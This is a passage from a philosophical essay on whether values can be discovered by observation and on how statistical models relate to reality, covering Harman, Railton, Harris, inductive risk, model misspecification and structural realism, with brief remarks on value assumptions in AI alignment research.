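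This reply leaves naturalism possible but gives us no reason to believe it. Chemists had a reason to identify water with H2O, because its composition explained much of what they already knew about what water does. A naturalist who wants to follow their example has to show that goodness or badness does something too. Some philosophers build this requirement into the definition of "natural". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* describes philosophers as "embarrassingly tongue-tied" when they have to say what makes a property natural, but one answer is that natural properties are those with causal or explanatory power. If that's right, asking whether values are facts of nature amounts to asking whether they explain anything.

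### The proton and the cat

In 1977 Harman argued that moral facts don't help explain what we observe. He compared two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, which makes the paths of particles visible, and thinks, "That's a proton." Someone else turns a corner, sees hoodlums pour petrol over a cat and set it on fire, and thinks, "That's wrong."

Harman counts both thoughts as observations because both come directly from perception. Both also rely on theories the observer already holds. They differ in what we need to assume to explain them. To explain why the physicist thought what she did, we have to suppose that a proton really went through the chamber. To explain your thought, Harman says, we only need to know about your upbringing and moral sensibility, and you would have thought the act was wrong whether or not it was.

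Course notes from Pomona College offer Harman some historical support. In a letter of about 1645, during the English Civil War, an officer in a besieged town describes how the defenders tied burning matches to dogs, cats and worn-out horses and drove them at the enemy. He calls this "recreation". If a person from one culture thinks "that's wrong" and a person from another thinks "that's funny", their cultures seem to explain the difference. (The officer may of course have been laughing at the enemy's panic and not at the animals.)

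A lecture handout, Harvard University's *The Explanatory Argument for Nihilism* (2022), breaks Harman's argument into steps, roughly as follows:

1. A non-moral fact is evidence for a moral fact only if it entails the moral fact, or if the moral fact is part of its best explanation.
2. The best explanation of a non-moral fact never includes a moral one.
3. No non-moral fact entails a moral fact.
4. So we can't have evidence for any moral fact.
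5. So there are no moral facts.

Step 3 is related to Hume's law. Step 5 doesn't seem to follow from step 4, since there can be facts we have no evidence for, such as the number of hairs Caesar had. But step 4 would still be a problem for anyone who hopes to learn values by observation, so a naturalist has to dispute one of the first three steps.

Nicholas Sturgeon attacked the second. Historians seem to use moral facts to explain other facts. They might say, as in an example from *Moral Explanations*, that the injustice of slavery contributed to its demise. Sturgeon proposed a test for such explanations, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) applies case by case. If an assumption is irrelevant to some fact, the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. If Hitler had not been morally depraved, he would have lacked the racism, paranoia and self-importance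 that led him to order the extermination of the Jews, and he wouldn't have ordered it. If slavery had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the movement against it would probably have grown more slowly. And if the hoodlums hadn't been doing anything wrong, they wouldn't have been burning a cat, so you wouldn't have thought they were.

Sturgeon accepts that some judgements fail the test. A man who hates children, and thinks that any child having fun must be up to no good, would condemn whatever they did, so wrongness has no part in explaining his judgement. Whether wrongness explains a particular person's judgements is therefore usually an empirical question.

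Harman might object that Sturgeon has changed too much, and that we should keep the petrol, the flames and the cat's pain exactly as they were and suppose only that the act was not wrong. You would still have judged it wrong. Sturgeon grants this, but points out that we are now supposing our basic moral beliefs are wildly mistaken, and that a parallel supposition gives the same result for the physicist. If her theories were wildly mistaken and such trails had nothing to do with protons, she would still have thought she saw one. So moral facts and physical facts either both pass the test or both fail it.

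That is a good answer to the claim that ethics has a special problem, but the test is too easy to pass. If the barometer hadn't fallen, there would have been no storm, yet the barometer doesn't explain the storm. Low air pressure explains both. Similarly, the hoodlums' cruelty might cause your judgement and also make the act wrong, while the wrongness causes nothing. *Moral explanation* (Majors, 2007) surveys the debate, including the limitations of this kind of test.

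The comparison with physics is also incomplete. Physicists can test their background theories in other experiments, and sometimes the result astonishes them. Ernest Rutherford did not believe that alpha particles fired at thin metal would ever bounce back. When some did, he revised his theory of the atom. Sturgeon's examples include no such surprise. A naturalist could bring ethics much closer to science by showing how experience corrects people who have the wrong values.

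### Lonnie and the glass of milk

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, tries to show that observation can discover values as facts of nature. He thinks we are entitled to believe in value facts if they hold independently of what anyone thinks about them and if we can interact with them in ways that shape what we think and do. He begins with what is good *for* a person and leaves morality until later.

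Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick, but he is also dehydrated and doesn't know it. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with perfect reasoning and complete, vivid knowledge of his own body, history and surroundings. If Lonnie-Plus were about to be in Lonnie's position, he would want himself to want clear fluids. On Railton's account, something is good for a person if it satisfies an interest that the person's fully informed self would identify in this way.

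Clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body and circumstances, and Lonnie-Plus wants them because he knows those facts. His wanting them isn't what makes them good for Lonnie. Railton compares this with an ideal physicist, who assigns a probability of one fifth to some radioactive decay because of the facts about the atoms.

The ordinary Lonnie doesn't know what Lonnie-Plus knows. He drinks the milk and feels worse. He notices a sign for 7-Up in a shop window, buys a bottle because it reminds him of home, and likes it. He has several more and wakes the next morning feeling much better. On later trips he falls ill in the same way and chooses similar drinks, until he comes to want clear drinks when he's ill abroad. Trial and error has brought his wants closer to his interests, though he may never find out why the drinks help.

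This gives the facts about Lonnie's good something to explain. Another traveller, Tad, is also dehydrated, but he wants clear fluids from the start and recovers sooner because his wants match his interests. Merely believing that his own wants matched his interests would not have helped Lonnie, so the belief can't replace the fact in the explanation. Railton also expects people to be better judges of their own interests than outsiders are, other things being equal, and to agree most about what is desirable in the areas of life where they are most alike. He says these predictions accord with widely held views, but doesn't claim to have confirmed them.

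A critic may object that the facts about Lonnie's body are the whole explanation and that his "good" adds nothing to it. Railton replies that atomic physics explains chemical valence, an atom's capacity to combine with others, yet nobody concludes that valence is unreal or explains nothing.

Railton accepts something close to the third step of the longer argument, that value exists only relative to conscious living beings. He says the value he describes "exists only because humans do". But he thinks facts about it are as objective as facts about stones, because they don't depend on our opinions. He rejects the fifth step, since Lonnie learned from experience what was good for him.

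Hempel could accept nearly all of this. "Clear fluids are good for Lonnie" sounds like a relative judgement whose goal, feeling better, is too obvious to mention. The hard cases are those where the goal is in question. Suppose a musician learns that her fully informed self would want her to give up music, and not for the sake of anything else she cares about. Why should she take any notice? Railton says that someone vividly convinced of this would presumably feel that it counted against carrying on. He concedes that reason and logic may not require this reaction, and that the effect might be "merely psychological".

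Zhuang (2025) concentrates on interests of this kind, which don't serve any further interest, and argues that Railton's account either can't easily explain why they have any authority over the person or becomes circular. For example, if the informed self just has different tastes, the musician can ignore them. If she ought to follow the informed self's wishes because it wants what is really good for her, we have used the idea of her good to explain her good.

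What is good for someone can also be morally bad. Railton admits that some people may be made in such a way that they need unpleasant things to flourish. So he defines moral rightness separately, as what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally and everyone were fully informed. Here too he looks for feedback. A society that ignores a group's interests creates a potential for unrest, even if everyone in it believes it is just. When unrest comes, it pushes the society to take those interests into account, as it did in revolts against feudalism and in campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining. Railton doesn't think this guarantees progress, since plantation slavery in the New World appeared late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

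This kind of feedback is less informative than the feedback Lonnie got from his stomach. Lonnie wanted to feel better, so when he felt worse, he could tell that he had made a mistake. A ruling class that wants only to stay in power may learn from a revolt that it needs more soldiers. To say that it has learned the wrong lesson, we need the premise that everyone's interests count equally, which comes from Railton's account of what morality is. Railton acknowledges the limits of this account. He says that a knave can agree that his conduct is unjust and ask, "But what is that to me?"

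### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised another objection, against the naturalists known as Cornell realists. According to Brogaard and Slote's *Against and For Ethical Naturalism* (2022), Cornell realists hold that moral properties are natural kinds that causally regulate our use of moral words. The model is again the word "water", which refers to H2O because H2O has guided our use of it all along. Hilary Putnam had imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where a different liquid fills the rivers and people call it "water". If someone there says "water is not H2O", he isn't disagreeing with us, because his word refers to something else.

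Horgan and Timmons tell the same story about moral words. In the short version in Muñoz (2014), *Moral Language and Moral Discovery*, pleasure regulates our use of "good", and beauty regulates the use of the same-sounding word on the other planet. Daniel, on Earth, says that only pleasure is good, and his twin says that this is false. If "good" works like "water", they are using different words and don't disagree. But they do seem to disagree, so "good" doesn't work like "water", and the naturalist can't use the example of water to answer Moore. *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth* presents the thought experiment as a revival of Moore's own argument, which was directed at definitions.

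Janice Dowell has challenged the use of such intuitions on the grounds that speaking English makes us fairly reliable about the meanings of English words, but not of words in an imaginary language. We might also explain the disagreement between Daniel and his twin as one about what to pursue, which they could have even if their words refer to different properties. If one of us wants to spend our holiday in the mountains and the other by the sea, we disagree in this way, although neither of us has said anything false.

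This second reply preserves the naturalist's theory of reference, but it has a serious drawback. Daniel and his twin would each be right about what is good in their own sense of the word. They could both know every natural fact about pleasure and beauty and still not know which to pursue.

### Harris on well-being

The best-known recent attempt to derive values from science is *The Moral Landscape* (2010) by Sam Harris, a writer with a doctorate in neuroscience. He argues that values are facts about the well-being of conscious creatures. Since their well-being depends on events in the world and states of their brains, which scientists study, he concludes that science can in principle determine human values. In the landscape of his title, the peaks stand for the greatest possible well-being and the valleys for the deepest misery. There may be many peaks, so different ways of life could be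 equally good.

Harris starts by imagining a universe in which every conscious creature suffers as much as it can for as long as it can. He says that if the word "bad" means anything, it applies to this. He argues that every other state of the universe is better, and that there are right and wrong ways to move towards the better ones.

His critics say that he has assumed what he needed to prove, that we ought to promote the well-being of conscious creatures. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah asked in a review whether science had shown that the right act is the one that most increases well-being. If it hasn't, the premise must have come from somewhere else. The example of the universe of total misery doesn't establish it, because people with very different moral views agree that such a universe would be bad. Even someone who thinks it wrong to break a promise when doing so would make people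 happier can agree.

Harris replies to Moore that it makes no sense to ask whether maximising well-being is good, because a person who doubts whether some pleasure is good is really asking whether it gets in the way of a deeper kind of well-being. This is plausible for the pleasure of heroin, but less plausible for a man who wonders whether to break a promise to his dead mother for a small increase in total happiness. He doesn't seem to be asking about a deeper kind of well-being.

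Harris's main reply to the critics is an analogy with health. Medicine can't prove that we should value health. "Health" is also hard to define, and our idea of it changes as people live longer. Yet nobody thinks this stops medicine from being a science, and doctors aren't troubled by someone who says that constant vomiting is his idea of being healthy. Every science has to take something for granted, if only that evidence and logical consistency matter. Harris therefore sees no reason why a science of morality should have to justify its own starting point when no other science does.

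This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that a field isn't scientific unless it can justify its goals. But the critics' complaint was that the value came from outside science, as it does in medicine. Medical research shows us how to achieve health once we have made it our goal, which is Hempel's relative judgement again. Ryan Born, who won Harris's competition for the best criticism of his book, argued that the comparison with evidence fails too. Respect for evidence guides scientists without determining what they will find, whereas the premise about well-being settles the most important question in ethics before any research begins.

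Even in medicine, a shared goal doesn't settle every question. Suppose a hospital has a limited supply of a painkiller. It can lower the pain of thirty people with mild headaches by two points each, or give all of it to one patient with severe burns and lower his pain by eight. A perfect brain scanner might confirm that the first option removes sixty points of pain and the second only eight. But two doctors who care equally about their patients' well-being could still disagree about whether to add up the points or put the worst-off patient first, and the scanner's measurements would not resolve their disagreement.

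Harris is right that many questions become matters for research once we accept his premise. One of his examples is whether beating schoolchildren does them any good. Many moral arguments are really about factual questions like this, and people on both sides are often wrong about the answer.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Naturalists try to find a place for values among the facts. Putnam instead argued, in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), that many facts were never free of values. The word "cruel", for example, can be used both to criticise and to describe. A parent who says that her child's teacher is very cruel has criticised him, and doesn't need to add that he is a bad teacher. But a historian can also write that a king was unusually cruel, or that the cruelties of his government caused several rebellions, and support these claims from documents.

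Philosophers who want to keep facts and values apart usually try to split words like "cruel" into a neutral description, perhaps "causes deep suffering", and an expression of disapproval. Putnam replies that no neutral description fits. Before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. And someone can be very cruel without causing obvious pain, for example by leading a gifted young person into debauchery so that she never uses her gifts. To know which new cases count as cruel, we have to understand what is bad about the old ones. Putnam calls this the entanglement of fact and value.

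Many sciences use words like this. Dung, in *Values in science and AI alignment research*, draws on Anna Alexandrova's idea of a mixed claim, an empirical claim about causes or statistics in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes reduce well-being" is a mixed claim because researchers must decide what counts as well-being before they can measure it. Dung's own example is research on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Whether training has made a system "harmless" depends partly on what we consider harmful. One could reply that such findings are conditional on a particular definition of "harmless", but Dung answers that researchers in the field often don't present them that way or discuss the ethical assumptions behind their measures.

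If Putnam is right, a historian who proves from documents that the king was cruel has established something evaluative, which would be a serious problem for the claim that observation can never teach us values. But Flew's point about "infidel" applies here too. An anthropologist who wants to predict which women a village would call "unchaste", even in new situations, has to understand the villagers' values, but she doesn't have to share them. The historian's readers go straight from "cruel" to "bad" because nearly all of them already think that cruelty is bad. Putnam shows that we can't always separate the description from the evaluation *within* a word, but we can still refuse to use the word.

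Maxwell (1999) argues more boldly in *Are There Objective Values?* that we can perceive the value of things much as we perceive colours. Many of Bach's contemporaries heard his music as a dry intellectual exercise. According to Maxwell, people who now think Bach one of the greatest artists have discovered the compassion and joy that were always in the music, though they know no more neutral facts about it than his contemporaries did. Maxwell thinks the relativist's view, that these people have merely acquired a taste for Bach, belittles what they have learned.

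Maxwell argues that if values really exist, we should expect to be wrong about them quite often, just as we are about the physical world. That makes it more important to know how we would discover our mistakes. Lonnie's mistake about the milk made him ill, but nothing similar happens to someone who always thinks Bach is dry. People who say this listener is missing something can rely only on what they hear in the music themselves.

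### How sure is sure enough?

A second argument that science involves values doesn't depend on any special vocabulary. In 1953 Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis. A scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the possibility of such mistakes inductive risk.

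Hempel points out that we can accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. We can't say what makes a good rule for accepting hypotheses until we have decided how good or bad each of these outcomes is.

Suppose a factory tests every batch of its product before shipping it. Good batches give an average reading of 0 and faulty ones an average of 3. Both sets of readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One batch in ten is faulty. The factory tests the hypothesis that a batch is good. If the reading is too high, it rejects the hypothesis and scraps the batch. The significance level is the probability that a good batch will be scrapped. If the factory scraps everything above 2.33, the level is 1 per cent. If it scraps everything above 0.84, the level is 20 per cent.

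For every 1,000 batches, the results are as follows, rounded to whole batches. The cost of scrapping one good batch is 1.

| Significance level | Good batches scrapped | Faulty batches shipped | Total cost if shipping a faulty batch costs 1 | Total cost if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 25 | 34 | 2,509 |
| 5% | 45 | 9 | 54 | 945 |
| 20% | 180 | 2 | 182 | 380 |

If the factory makes belt buckles, a faulty batch might mean some refunds, and the two mistakes might be about equally bad. The best of the three levels is then 1 per cent. If it makes painkillers and a faulty batch is poisonous, the managers might count shipping one as a hundred times worse than wasting a good one. The best level is then 20 per cent, even though the factory throws away a fifth of its good batches. The 5 per cent that many scientists use out of habit isn't best for either product. The machine, the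 readings and the proportion of faulty batches are the same in both cases, so only how bad the two mistakes are can explain why the best levels differ.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. If a batch gives a reading of 1.5, exactly halfway between the two averages, the probability that it is faulty stays at one in ten, because good and faulty batches are equally likely to give that reading. The buckle maker and the drug maker agree on this probability, but the buckle maker ships the batch and the drug maker scraps it.

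Rudner had already considered this reply. A scientist who reports a probability of one in ten has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is one in ten, and she could be wrong about that too. According to Dung, Heather Douglas has since argued that the risk of error also affects earlier decisions, such as which method to use and how to classify the data. In practice a scientist can't attach a probability to every such decision, so Jeffrey's division of labour is at best an ideal.

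Even if Rudner and Douglas are right that science uses values, it doesn't follow that science can establish them. The managers chose the figure of 100 before they ran the test, and the machine would have given the same readings if they had chosen 1. Hempel accepts that rules for accepting hypotheses depend on values, but he denies that a value judgement can be evidence for a hypothesis. If a scientist supported a claim about radiation around the earth with rocket data and the statement that it is good to find out the truth, we would ignore the statement about truth.

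The argument does weaken one common way of contrasting science with ethics. A. J. Ayer wrote that people can argue about moral questions only if they presuppose some system of values. Railton answers that the same is true of scientific questions, since what it is rational for someone to believe depends partly on her ends. If relying on values made ethics hopelessly subjective, it would make physics so too.

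Suppose the managers visit a hospital, see what a poisonous batch does to people, and raise their figure from 100 to 1,000. Hempel allows for cases like this, but he would say that the new information led them to change their values without confirming the new ones. Railton could say that they had learned something about how bad poisoning is, much as Lonnie learned something about milk. The managers' change of mind would look the same whichever description was correct.

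## How does a statistical model differ from the reality it describes?

The factory managers used a model in which the readings from good and faulty batches follow two bell curves, though no real machine produces readings that follow a bell curve exactly. The longer argument against learning values from observation starts from this kind of gap. It holds that objective knowledge takes the form of models and that a model is not the thing it models. People who argue this way often quote "the map is not the territory" and "all models are wrong", but both slogans come from authors who thought that models can tell us a great deal about the world.

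### The map and the territory

Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer, compared language with a map in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931, and again in a book two years later. His example was a map of Paris, Dresden and Warsaw, which lie in that order from west to east. If a map puts Paris between the other two, travellers who follow it will waste effort, and somebody who urgently needs a doctor may suffer. Korzybski said that a map is not the territory, but that a correct map has "a similar structure to the territory, which accounts for its usefulness".

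Matthew Edney, a historian of cartography, explains in *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity* how the second half of that sentence got lost. In 1939 S. I. Hayakawa, who popularised Korzybski's ideas, left out the similarity of structure when he restated them as three claims: a map is not the territory it stands for, it does not represent all of the territory, and people can go on making maps of maps indefinitely. Edney finds that later writers who cite Korzybski are often repeating Hayakawa.

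Korzybski discussed a perfect map, an idea he took from the philosopher Josiah Royce. Royce imagined someone levelling a piece of ground in England and drawing a map of the country on it, exact in every detail. Since the map is now part of England, it must include a picture of itself, which must include another, and so on without end. Nobody could finish such a map, but a motorist driving from London to York doesn't need one, and the map in her car may be correct about every road it shows.

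In *Science and Sanity* (1933), Korzybski claimed that mathematics is the only language similar in structure to the world and our nervous system. He therefore offers little support for the view that equations can't tell us about reality.

### "All models are wrong"

The other slogan belongs to the statistician George Box. Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, used it as a heading in its longer form, "All models are wrong but some are useful". He thought it would be very remarkable if a simple model could represent any real system exactly. His example was the ideal gas law,

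PV = RT

where P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, T its temperature and R a constant. No real gas obeys this law exactly. But it is often a good approximation, and Box adds that its form is informative, because it comes from a physical picture of how gas molecules behave. He says there is no need to ask whether such a model is true, because if we mean the *whole* truth, the answer has to be no.

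A witness who says that the car was red hasn't told the whole truth about it, but she may have said nothing false. The gas law is incomplete, since it doesn't mention the colour of the gas, and it is also slightly false about the pressure. The slogan "all models are wrong" covers both faults, so people can easily move from the harmless claim that every model leaves something out to the alarming claim that every model misleads us about what it includes.

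Box gave a practical reason why models stay imperfect. Suppose a statistician assumes that the errors in her data follow a bell curve. Someone objects that extreme errors may be more common than that, so she adds a parameter. Then someone objects that the errors may be lopsided, or that each may resemble the one before. Such objections never run out, so Box advised scientists to start with a simple model, reason for a while as if it were true, and then look for its faults by examining the residuals, which are the differences between what the model predicts and what happened. He compared this to a chemist examining what has passed through a filter.

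The philosopher Deborah Mayo points out in *Deconstructing Larry Wasserman* (2013) that the founders of modern statistics already knew their models were idealisations. She thinks this is no reason to give up on truth, because "one can learn true things from idealized models."

### What a statistical model is

The formal definition makes the slogan easier to assess. Let 𝒳 be the set of all the data that researchers might observe, and let Θ be a set of parameters. A statistical model is then a set of probability distributions on 𝒳, one for each parameter:

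{P_θ : θ ∈ Θ}

*A Useful Algebraic System of Statistical Models* (2015) reports that theorists largely agree on this definition, and cites Peter McCullagh's long list of authors who use something like it. The parameters are mostly labels for the distributions. *To Describe or Construct Statistical Learning Models Using the Category-theoretical Language* (2026) starts from the set of distributions alone and treats the version with parameters as essentially the same.

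In the drug trial, the researchers might suppose that each patient's pain rating comes from a bell curve with mean a − bd and standard deviation s, where d is again 1 with the drug and 0 without it. Choosing values for the parameters, such as a = 6, b = 2 and s = 1.5, picks out one distribution from the set. If the researchers estimate b to be 2 and report only the averages, they get the simple equation R = a − 2d.

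This model is misspecified, which means that none of its distributions is the one that produced the data. A bell curve allows for ratings of 4.37 and −1, while the patients circle whole numbers from 0 to 10. But the researchers could use a much larger model, with *every* possible distribution over those eleven numbers for each group of patients. If the ratings within a group are independent and come from the same distribution, this model includes the true one. So if "wrong" means "misspecified", it isn't obvious that all models are wrong.

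In 2015, the statistician Mark van der Laan called the slogan that all models are wrong "complete nonsense" in Amstat News, the magazine of the American Statistical Association, and urged his colleagues to go back to estimation with true models. *In Response to 'Statistics as a Science, Not an Art'* (2015), a letter in reply, defended the view that for some problems all models are wrong, but parametric models, which describe the distribution with a few numbers, are still useful.

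Van der Laan is right that a model can be large enough to include the truth. But even the large model of the pain ratings assumes that they are independent, although patients on the same ward may talk to each other about whether the pills are working. Larry Wasserman, the statistician whom Mayo was answering, says it is usually a fiction that any distribution generated the data. A model large enough to allow for everything also predicts very little.

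The definition alone doesn't explain how a model relates to the world. *The algebra and machine representation of statistical models* (2020) objects that the definition reduces a model to a black box that turns parameters into distributions, and doesn't address how a model bears on a scientific theory. To see how models differ from reality, we need to look separately at deliberate simplification, misspecification, non-identifiability and the choice of what to measure.

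### Laws that hold only in models

Scientists often simplify by making assumptions they know are false, such as that planets are points or that surfaces are frictionless. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argued that even the fundamental laws of physics hold exactly only for the objects in models.

According to Newton's law of gravitation, any two bodies attract each other with a force that depends on their masses and the distance between them. Two electrons have mass, but they fly apart because the electric force that repels them is enormously stronger than gravity. The law is therefore false as a description of how electrons move. Adding "if no other forces act" makes it true, but then it describes hardly anything, because other forces nearly always act. Cartwright therefore argues that a law of physics can't both be true and explain a lot.

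The natural reply is that the law describes only gravity's contribution. The electrons do attract each other slightly, but the electric force pushing them apart is much stronger. Cartwright answers that although physicists add up separate forces when they calculate, this doesn't show that those forces exist in nature alongside the total. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since engineers who leave out one of the forces get the wrong total.

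In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright discusses a banknote swept across a city square by the wind, an example she took from Otto Neurath. No model in mechanics predicts where the note will land. Most physicists believe that it obeys the same laws as a falling cannonball, but in circumstances too complicated to calculate. Cartwright thinks their evidence, which comes mainly from controlled experiments, doesn't support such a general belief.

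Even so, Cartwright believes in electrons, because physicists can explain what they observe by saying what electrons cause. She also accepts the narrower laws that describe how particular materials and instruments behave. If she is right, physicists know less about universal laws than they suppose, but they still know a good deal about the world.

### When the model leaves out the truth

Unlike deliberate simplification, misspecification can happen without researchers knowing it, and collecting more data does not correct it. In 1982 the econometrician Halbert White worked out what happens with large amounts of data when researchers fit a misspecified model by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Peter Huber had published a related result in 1967.

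Suppose g is the true distribution and f_θ is the distribution in the model with parameter θ. Statisticians measure how far f_θ is from g by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which lecture notes from Stanford University define as follows:

D(g‖f_θ) = ∫ g(x) log [g(x) / f_θ(x)] dx

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive if they differ. White showed that, under suitable conditions, the estimate converges to the θ that minimises D(g‖f_θ) as the data accumulate. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) calls this value the pseudo-true parameter. In a review of White's later book, the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes the result as convergence to the best approximation to the truth instead of to the truth.

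We can see why by splitting the logarithm in the formula:

D(g‖f_θ) = E[log g(X)] − E[log f_θ(X)]

Here E stands for the average over data from the true distribution. The first term doesn't depend on θ, so the divergence is smallest when the second average is largest. Maximum likelihood picks the θ that maximizes the average of log f_θ over the observed data, which nearly equals the second average when there is enough data.

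For example, suppose a gambler is convinced that a coin favours heads, so he considers only probabilities of heads from 0.6 to 0.9, but the coin is fair. For a coin, we replace the integral with a sum over heads and tails, and the divergence is about 0.02 if he chooses 0.6 and 0.51 if he chooses 0.9. As he tosses the coin more times, his estimate will tend to 0.6, the value in his range closest to the truth.

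A mistake about the shape of a relationship can do more damage. Suppose that y = x², that x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that a researcher fits a straight line y = a + bx. She uses least squares, which means choosing a and b to make the average squared error as small as possible. (This is the same as maximum likelihood if she assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with a constant spread.) The average values of x, x² and x³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so with unlimited data she gets:

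- b = (covariance of x and x²) / (variance of x) = (1/4 − 1/2 × 1/3) / (1/3 − 1/4) = (1/12) / (1/12) = 1
- a = (average of x²) − b × (average of x) = 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6

The line is therefore y = x − 1/6. Between 0 and 1 it is never off by more than 1/6, but at x = 2 it predicts 2 − 1/6, or about 1.83, when the true value is 4. More data from the same range will not correct this. It will only shrink the margin of error the researcher calculates around 1.83, making her surer of a wrong answer. Van der Laan also warns that confidence intervals from a false model will eventually have no chance of including the right answer.

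The answer also depends on which values of x the researcher observes. Peng Ding works through three cases in *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), with random noise added to y. The last column below gives the value of each of his lines when extended to x = 2, where the true average of y is 4.

| Range of x in the data | Best straight line | Prediction at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | y = x − 1/6 | 1.83 |
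| −1 to 0 | y = −x − 1/6 | −2.17 |
| −1 to 1 | y = 1/3 | 0.33 |

So three researchers could study the same curve and report that y rises with x, that it falls with x, and that it has nothing to do with x. If the true relationship were a straight line, they would all find the same line. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) proves this more generally, and *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) puts the lesson briefly: if the model is wrong and the values of x are random, "it matters where the regressors fall". (The regressors are the x variables.)

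Without noise, the researcher would see the curve at once and notice her mistake. In Ding's version the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and between 0 and 1 the curve differs so little from the line that she would need about 1,400 observations to have a good chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. Box, who worried about cases like this, pointed out that fitting a wrong model tends to hide its faults, because the fitted parameters are the ones that make the residuals look most like random noise. He also cites a published analysis that ignored the similarity between successive economic measurements, and so made a standard measure of the strength of the evidence about ten times too large.

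### When the data cannot decide

Data can also be useless for choosing between two hypotheses even if one of them is exactly true. Suppose researchers ask a very large number of patients how well they slept last night (X) and how free of pain they were (Y). They rescale the answers so that X and Y each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and find that the correlation between them is 0.8. This is what we would expect if good sleep relieves pain, according to the equation

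Y = 0.8X + U

where U stands for everything else that affects pain. It is also what we would expect if freedom from pain helps people sleep:

X = 0.8Y + V

If U and V follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 0.36, and each is independent of the cause in its equation, the two hypotheses give the same probability to every set of answers. For example, both imply that patients who happen to have slept well enough to score 1 on X will have an average Y of 0.8. So the researchers couldn't tell the hypotheses apart even by surveying everyone on earth.

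But the hypotheses imply different results if a doctor intervenes. Suppose a sleeping pill that acts only on sleep sets every patient's X to 1. If sleep affects pain, the average Y will rise to 0.8. If pain affects sleep, the average Y will stay at 0, because the pill has changed only the effect. A doctor deciding whether to give sleeping pills for pain needs to know which hypothesis is true, and she can't learn that from the survey.

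Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Unlike misspecification, it can occur even when every assumption is true. It also depends on the kind of data available. Researchers could soon tell the two hypotheses apart by running a trial in which they chose at random who got the sleeping pill. Sometimes even a survey would be enough. If U and V didn't follow bell curves, and the researchers could assume straight-line relationships and no hidden common cause, the data could reveal which variable was the cause. Anyone who tries to infer what people want from what they do faces the same kind of problem, because different wants can lead to the same behaviour.

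### What the maker leaves out

A model has terms only for what its maker chose to measure. The equation for the drug trial has no term for nausea, or for whether patients could go back to work. Box represents the error in a model as the combined effect of all the inputs the modeller left out, usually because nobody knows what they are. He says that even errors that look completely random may depend on an input no one has recognised yet.

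Leaving a variable out of a model can reverse its conclusion. Suppose the researchers have no trial and rely on hospital records. Patients with mild pain rate it 4 without the drug and 2 with it. Patients with severe pain rate it 8 without the drug and 6 with it. Nurses give the drug mostly to those suffering most, so 80 per cent of the patients who take it have severe pain, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. The average rating is then 5.2 with the drug and 4.8 without it. However many records the researchers collect, a model with no term for severity will make the drug appear to worsen pain slightly, although the drug lowers every patient's rating by two points.

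Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, list many faults of this kind as reasons not to train AI systems simply to match observed human behaviour. The people in a sample may differ from the people researchers want to study. A questionnaire may capture a complex idea badly, and those who refuse to answer may be unlike those who agree. A larger sample, they say, reduces only the error due to chance. They also discuss the inevitably imperfect fit between the world and what researchers can observe and formalise, which some statisticians call the problem of adequation.

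Choosing what to measure is partly a decision about what matters, so it involves values, as does deciding how much evidence is enough. A trial that records pain but not nausea treats nausea as unimportant, whatever its designers think. The designers can fix this by asking patients about nausea and how much they mind it, then adding a term to the model for how much they mind. The choice of what to measure explains why a particular model omits something, but it doesn't show that no model could include it.

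### Getting the structure right

Many philosophers of science think that the best models get something important right even when they are wrong about a great deal. Successful theories in the history of physics have often turned out to be mistaken about what the world contains, which suggests that today's theories will too. Yet it would be strange if theories that predict so well had nothing to do with the truth.

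In "Structural Realism: The Best of Both Worlds?" (1989), John Worrall offered a way to accept both points. In the 1820s, Augustin-Jean Fresnel derived equations for how much light a surface such as glass reflects and how much it lets through. He believed light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic medium that fills all of space. The ether does not exist, but James Clerk Maxwell's later theory, in which light consists of electric and magnetic fields, leads to the same equations. According to Worrall, Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about its structure, meaning the relations the equations describe. Structural realism is the view that we should expect our best theories to be right about structure. Worrall admits that this case is unusual, because old equations more often survive only as approximations to new ones.

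Structural realism is a more careful version of Korzybski's often forgotten claim that a correct map has a structure similar to the territory's. It faces an objection that the mathematician Max Newman raised against Bertrand Russell in 1928. If all we know is that some things in the world have a certain structure, we know almost nothing except how many things there are, because we can find relations with that structure among any things, provided there are enough of them. For example, breakfast, lunch and dinner come in an order, with one in the middle, just as Paris, Dresden and Warsaw do. Three dots in a row are a map of the cities and not of the meals only because we know what the dots stand for and that left means west.

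So structural knowledge is informative only if we also know something about what has the structure. This may not be a serious problem for physics, since physicists can point to the glass and the beam of light. It is harder to say whether a structural description of an experience such as pain leaves out something important.

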